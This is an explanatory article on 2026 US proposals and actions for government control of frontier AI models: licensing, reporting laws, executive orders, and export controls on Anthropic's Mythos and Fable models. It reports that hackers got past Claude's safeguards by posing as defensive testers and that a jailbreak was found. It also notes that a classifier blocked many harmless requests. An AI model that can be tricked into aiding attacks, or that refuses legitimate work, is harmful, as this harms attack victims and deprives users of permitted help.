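# Calls for central government control of frontier AI models after cyberattacks by AI agents

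## Forms of government control and what was tried before April 2026

In 2026 lawmakers and officials in the United States and several other countries proposed putting the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models under central government control. They were responding to new models that could find and exploit software flaws faster than earlier ones, and to break-ins by several companies' AI agents at the computer systems of real organisations. Some proposals would only require a company to report an accident, while others would let an official forbid a release or order a model off the market. Most built on earlier ideas, as American politicians had been arguing about licences, tests and reports for such models since 2023. By March 2026 two states had passed laws, one president had issued an order that the next revoked, and a federal testing bill was in committee.

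### Terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Many statutes use a *compute threshold* because it is countable. They apply to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, often 10^26. This number is only a rough measure of capability, since better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. The *developer* is the company or group that trains the model, as distinct from those who deploy or use it.

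Training produces the *model weights*, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model, which is why several of the laws below deal with theft. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, creating an *open-weight model* that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter, and nobody can retrieve the copies that people have downloaded.

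An *AI agent* is a model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. An agent can run the attack code it writes, whereas a chatbot needs a person to run it. Developers therefore test agents in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to prevent them from reaching outside systems. *Loss of control* means that a model acts outside the limits its developer set, in a way the developer did not intend or could not immediately stop.

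### From reporting to shutdown

The table lists the main forms of control from lightest to heaviest.

| Form of control | Who decides | When | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | The developer decides on release; officials learn of failures | After something has gone wrong | A fine |
| Voluntary testing | The developer, who may ignore the results | Before release, by agreement | No legal consequence |
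| Mandatory pre-release review | The government decides on the testing; the law may or may not add a veto | Before release | Fines, and no lawful release until the developer complies |
| Access limits | The government decides who may use the model | At release or later | Penalties under export-control or similar law |
| Licensing | An agency grants, refuses or revokes permission | Before development or release, and for as long as the licence runs | No lawful release |
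| Emergency order | An official or a court, as the law provides | At any time, once a danger is imminent | Whatever penalties the law attaches to defying the order |

Mandatory review is the hardest of these forms of control to classify. Lawmakers can require a developer to submit a model for testing but let the developer decide whether to release it, or they can let the testers block the release, in which case the review is effectively a licence.

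The order of the table is also approximate. A ban on foreign users could cost a company more than a licence that an agency grants to every applicant, and voluntary schemes can become binding in practice. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a note to clients on the voluntary testing scheme of June 2026, warned that the scheme's terms might end up in procurement standards and government contracts. A company that sells to the government would then find it hard to stay out.

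### Licensing proposals in the Senate, 2023

Licensing, one of the heavier forms of control, was among the first ideas to reach Congress. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* describes this proposal as the centrepiece of his testimony, and PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that he had either an American or a global agency in mind.

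Senator Lindsey Graham liked the idea and wanted only certified programs to operate. Gary Marcus, a professor who testified at the same hearing, pointed to the Food and Drug Administration as an example. Under that approach, according to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, a developer would have to make a safety case and prove that a program's benefits outweigh its harms. This test is much stricter than Altman's, and would presumably keep a model off the market if nobody could yet measure its risks.

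Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a framework that included licensing on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Under the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as OpenAI's then-leading GPT-4, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules. The senators also wanted export controls to keep advanced models from China, Russia and other adversaries. They did not set a threshold for which models would need a licence or a penalty for breaking the rules.

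Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year. A later, narrower framework by Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of only the very largest models, and only against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks (Senator Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

### Executive Order 14110

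President Joe Biden chose a lighter form of control that needed no new law. On 30 October 2023 he signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, or Executive Order 14110. Its reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Each company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights and how they were protected, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run relating to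 biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

The definition behind the duty resembles the 2026 problem. It covered models that could enable "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", as well as models that could evade human control through deception. A model with the underlying ability was covered even if it had safeguards. Because nobody could yet measure such abilities well, the order also set an interim computing threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biden used a separate emergency power, aimed at foreign hackers, to direct the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers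 who trained large models on their machines.

All this gave the government information and very little else. A company could report alarming test results and release the model the next day. But reporting was binding while the duty lasted. In January 2024 the White House announced that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from the developers of the most powerful systems. That September, after a pilot survey, the Commerce Department proposed making the duty a standing regulation (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024).

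President Donald Trump revoked the order four months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), where he gave no reason related to AI. The weakness of control by executive order is that the next president can end it with a signature.

### California and New York

California's legislature went further than Biden in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have required shutdown mechanisms for frontier models and extensive testing before launch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it over fears for the state's competitiveness, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. On 29 September 2025 he signed a frontier AI bill that has neither requirement. It was the country's first frontier AI safety law, according to Goodwin's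 *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they deploy a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. The state does not approve models before release.

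A company that violates its own framework breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework and may loosen it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. How much this requirement restricts a company therefore depends on what the company was willing to promise.

The incident reporting rules have a gap that matters more for later events, because on a plain reading they would usually not require a developer to report an agent that broke into a company's network, copied some files and hurt nobody. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model counts if it realises a catastrophic risk, which means more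 than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Deceiving the developer can also count, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same gap because it uses California's definitions. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature passed a first version in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, and after negotiations she signed the final text on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

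The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can write further rules. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and those that fail to file risk a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons. The office does not judge the models, so the requirement creates a register of companies, although it resembles licensing.

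### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal returned with a federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over their code, training data and weights on request, but it would not require a licence. Nobody could deploy such a model, including by open-source release, without complying. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different threshold, but Congress would have to approve it.

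The programme's testers would attack each model with the skill of a sophisticated adversary, partly in classified settings, and give the developer a formal report. To deploy a model, a developer must participate in the programme and hand over materials, but no clause lets the Secretary refuse a model that tests badly. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals", which the bill's text does not support. The senators did not define participation or set the department a deadline for finishing its tests, so a slow department might delay a release even without a veto.

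The bill defines loss of control broadly, whereas the states define it narrowly. Its definition covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended, even if no harm results. Read literally, this includes many ordinary malfunctions. The breadth would cause few problems in this bill, because the definition is only used to decide what testers look for. It would matter much more if a later law used the same definition to decide when a system could be shut down.

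Under the senators' programme, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing and on monitoring computing hardware. The department would also have to develop options "including potential nationalization" if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Here the term means roughly a system that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks and might escape their control. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

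Blumenthal argued that companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing, and Hawley argued that Congress needed better information about the risks. The White House was warning at the time that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the country against China. Biometric Update also reported a different criticism from Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who said that testing before deployment is important but cannot catch every risk, so governments need reports of what goes wrong afterwards. The bill has no standing system for such reports. People also disagreed about the choice of department. The Department of Energy runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers and has experience in national security work, but an independent commission would have been the more obvious choice for a regulator.

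The bill did not reach a vote. The Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action after that.

### Federal policy up to March 2026

The Trump administration took the opposite approach. In January 2025 Trump signed an order to reduce the regulatory burden on AI, and in July his administration published an action plan for American "global AI dominance", based on faster innovation, more data centres and energy, and diplomacy. The plan included security as a principle of good design. WilmerHale described the administration's general approach in these documents as deregulatory and "hands-off".

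The Trump administration's main regulatory target was the states. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later. In March 2026 the White House followed with a National Policy Framework, which contained recommendations to Congress for a single federal approach. Displacing state laws with a federal law on the same subject is called *preemption*. Senator Ted Cruz had been pressing for federal rules to prevent what he called a chaotic patchwork. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had called a proposed ten-year preemption of state AI rules "too blunt". He wanted Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for limiting risk before release.

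Congress had enacted neither by the end of March 2026. Some leading developers let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models under voluntary agreements, but no federal rule required developers to submit a model for review before releasing it.

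## Claude Mythos and the June 2026 order on early government access

By early June 2026 the Trump administration, which had spent a year removing rules on AI, had ordered officials to design a scheme for government access to the most capable models before release. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April, prompted the change. Worry about hacking by AI had been growing since the previous autumn, when Anthropic caught hackers using an earlier Claude model to do most of the work of a spying campaign.

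### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company found and stopped a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. In mid-September 2025 the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic said Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

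The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by presenting their requests as defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm. Such deception is hard to detect because testing a network's security and attacking it require much the same work from a model. Anthropic banned the accounts and added ways to detect such attacks. But a developer that cannot tell attackers from defenders by their requests has to consider who is making them, as Anthropic did when it had a much stronger model to release.

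### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose abilities include hacking, on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities on its own in every major operating system and web browser. These are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. The model could also chain several flaws into one attack.

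Anthropic did not make the model generally available. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the participants as a few major technology companies. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) put the number of participants at 150 by the start of June.

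No law required any of this. The Defense Department had also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company insisted on guarantees that the military would not use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Yet by May, the administration was pressing to get Mythos for federal agencies so they could test their own systems (Insurance Journal, 2026).

### Outside tests of Mythos Preview

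IAPS wanted policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk that needed urgent action. Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that fears of unfettered hacking were overstated. The published tests partly support both views.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reported testing the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude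 Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic, averaged 16.

However, the simulated network was an easy target. It had no staff defending it and few of the security tools a real company would run, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would get through good defences.

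Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished two skills that most of the public debate had treated as one. An attacker has to find a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a program, and then develop an exploit, which is a way to use that weakness, such as the exact input that makes the program run the attacker's code.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and plotted models on it by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models is uncertain, but the jump above the trend is clear. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which did perform about as well as GPT-5.5,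 but the version that Glasswing participants received in April was much stronger.

Mythos Preview's gain in finding flaws is harder to establish. At 21 notable organisations, records of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Project Glasswing also brought a lot of new money to the search, so the model may not explain the whole increase. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Curl, a widely used and heavily audited software project, offers a useful comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

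Other partners were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new class of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview mainly saved people time, because it was better at judging which flaws were serious and produced fewer false alarms.

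Withholding one model protects people less if rival models can already find the same weaknesses. Mythos Preview shortened the time between finding a flaw and having a working attack. Epoch AI expected that wide access to such models would force software makers to patch much faster. It published its analysis on 11 June, after the White House had acted.

### Testing agreements and the "FDA for AI"

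In late April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some of these officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

CAISI was already running such a scheme. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which had offered models for testing since 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, partly in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with some or all safeguards removed so that testers can see what a model could do if someone defeated them. By 5 May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

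The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went much further, telling Fox Business that the White House was studying an order to hold back new models that might create vulnerabilities until they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". He thought it "really quite likely" that the testing would extend to every AI company. Hassett was in effect describing a licence, as Gary Marcus had when he pointed senators to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2023.

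His colleagues almost immediately distanced themselves from the remark. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that evening that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported. David Sacks, who had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a White House advisory council, also played it down. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) took the episode as a sign that the administration had not agreed on what to do next.

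Part of the disagreement was about who should do the testing, which spy agencies and the Commerce Department both wanted to control. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, preferred to build on CAISI. It endorsed a suggestion by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, an arrangement that would need no new law. It also warned that later administrations would use any regulatory choke point as a political tool.

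### The May draft and the cancelled signing

An early version of the order would have compelled companies to share their models, according to a CNN report cited in Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*. Officials then made participation voluntary. Under the draft that circulated in the third week of May, developers of "covered frontier models" would give the government access for 90 days before public release and give some operators of critical infrastructure early access. Axios' *Scoop* on the draft described the 90 days as a minimum, but Axios described it as a maximum a few days later.

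Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, describes a leaked text in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service, would evaluate the models in secret. Civilian bodies would help decide which models to include. The text already had a clause saying that the order should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, but Sacks still told a senior official that he worried the reviews might one day become mandatory.

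Trump was due to sign the order on the afternoon of 21 May, with AI executives present. He spoke with Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI between the previous evening and that morning, and he called off the ceremony hours before it was to start. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, without naming them, and added that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said that several of the invited executives could not come.

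Industry sources also had narrower complaints. One asked why the Treasury Department should lead the work of finding and fixing vulnerabilities, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the federal standards agency usually did that work. The same source asked whether a developer that had given its model to the American government for up to 90 days could still share it with allied governments for their own tests. This question mattered in practice because Britain's institute had just produced some of the most informative public results on Mythos Preview.

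### The text of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Sacks declared victory, but a critical comment in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* described the order as a significant loss for his side and the cut from 90 days to 30 as the only major difference from the leaked draft.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, centers on its third section. That section gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The Commerce Department,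 which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

California's law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold they can check themselves. The order uses a secret benchmark instead, so developers depend on officials, who share the results only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that companies could decline the programme but not the label. His reading of the order is accurate, though the order attaches no duty to the label.

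The same officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the industry. Under it a developer could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that get the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

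The order's 30-day period runs before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners". The government therefore gets access first, then the partners, then the public. Breaking Defense and others instead described the 30 days as a period before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so a developer that took part in every stage could wait well over 30 days before selling its model to the public. The choice of partners also differs from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic ran itself.

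The order's second section deals with defence. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, whose participation was again voluntary. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software flaws so that organisations did not duplicate or disrupt one another's scans, confirm that reported flaws were real, prioritise repairs and get them to users. The Department of Homeland Security was to make it easier for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures respond fairly directly to Mythos Preview, which had sped up the supply of exploits and so made slow patching more dangerous.

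The order's only coercive provision directs the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". Developers face no penalty under the order for staying out of the framework. The order also does not address agents that break into systems without being told to, although that became the main worry within weeks.

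Another clause states that nothing in the third section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Sacks said that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The clause is weaker than that, because it only tells officials not to read the section as a source of licensing power and does not affect their powers under other laws. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement by this order anyway, because he needed either a new statute from Congress or an existing one, and he cited none. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models under separate authority. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*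 called the administration's conduct a stark contradiction of the clause. That conduct went against the clause's spirit, but the clause did not prohibit it.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline and then declined to publish it. At a White House meeting on 4 August, they went through the document with invited companies but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Public knowledge of it therefore comes from people who were briefed or were working from memory.

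According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of that day, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the models would sit in high-security storage, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. The officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to their final form, which makes sense for testing but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find. A September Axios *Scoop* (2026) added that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents their models caused before release.

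Keeping the benchmark secret has an obvious justification, because a published list of hacking tests would help both attackers and any developer that wanted to train its model to a particular score. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the rules on who may take part and how long a review lasts. Industry sources told Semafor, in *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a process they had not seen. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill for civilian oversight, instead responded to the secrecy by arguing in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that the work belongs in a civilian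 agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The race with China

Trump cancelled the May ceremony because of the most common objection to government review, which is that if American companies wait while officials test their models, Chinese companies that do not wait will catch up and win customers abroad. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks reportedly told Trump that the new system could slow a technology that had become integral to the American economy. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) later argued that the limits on release that followed the order could likewise help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

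Görgen replied that a voluntary order could not be the "blocker" Trump had called it. That seems too hasty, because a voluntary order can still cause delays if every leading developer feels it has to join. Sacks had this worry about the draft.

A better reply considers the length of the delay. Sacks said in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. On that estimate, a 90-day wait would have used up half of the American lead, and a 30-day wait about a sixth. He called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. That holds if the government's tests run alongside the company's own final checks and the partner stage is short. Without any order, Anthropic had waited about nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview on 7 April and first offering the public a model of that class, Claude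 Fable 5. A developer can also keep training its next model while officials test the last one, so a short review reduces its sales more than it slows its research.

Supporters of early access can also cite the Chinese threat. If hackers in China will soon have tools as good as Mythos Preview, American banks and hospitals need to repair their software before then, and they can do that only if they get the strongest models first. Sacks himself wanted the government to focus on hardening American systems, which is the purpose of the clearinghouse and the trusted partners.

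How much time this gains is uncertain, because the framework cannot hold back anyone in China. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese open-weight models. The defenders' head start may also be shorter than the gap between the best American and Chinese models. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

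## The export controls on Anthropic and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary review, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The US government had never before taken a commercial AI model out of use or applied export-control law to a particular model. The controls lasted 18 days, during which OpenAI agreed, at the administration's request, to delay the general release of its new model, GPT-5.6.

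### The jailbreak report and the order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for the general public. Fable 5's classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, blocked most work that looked like hacking, including many requests that were probably harmless. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

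*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved access to Mythos for 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

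The two sides give different accounts of 12 June. David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when he refused. Digital Today reports that the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings by then and that Bessent told Amodei, "You're making the wrong decision." An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. Both accounts could be largely true if officials pressed the company for hours without giving it much evidence.

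Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Amodei had read the letter, realised that the models would have to go offline, and called Lutnick. Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), so the shutdown of American users was deliberate and not the result of clumsy drafting.

### How the controls ended

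Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of about 100 approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 until 30 June, when he lifted all the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

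Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The June order had let each developer choose whether to provide early access.

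Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did.

### Export law and a hosted model

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and regulations based on it. It usually works from published rules and lists, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to tell a company privately, and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export, as Lutnick did. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

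Under US export control law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export, called a *deemed export*. If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a French colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to France. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Lutnick's order therefore covered users in allied countries, visa holders in the United States and some of Anthropic's own researchers.

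A company can block users by country far more easily than by nationality. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Checking the people who log in would not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out to clients that many businesses build a model into their own software, so a foreign employee may be using it without an Anthropic account.

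Whether Commerce had the power to do this is doubtful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

- *The weights.* These fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect the developer's foreign staff and hardly anyone else.
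- *The outputs.* The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which might cover an answer containing attack code.
- *Access to the running model.* This is what Lutnick restricted, and it is the hardest to defend.

The bureau itself had taken the opposite view in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, when it told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power, though they may only have wanted to settle a doubt.

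Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a rival can train a copy on the model's answers to millions of questions, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. Engineers can also reconstruct source code, with effort, from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the regulations do not treat handing over that version as a deemed export.

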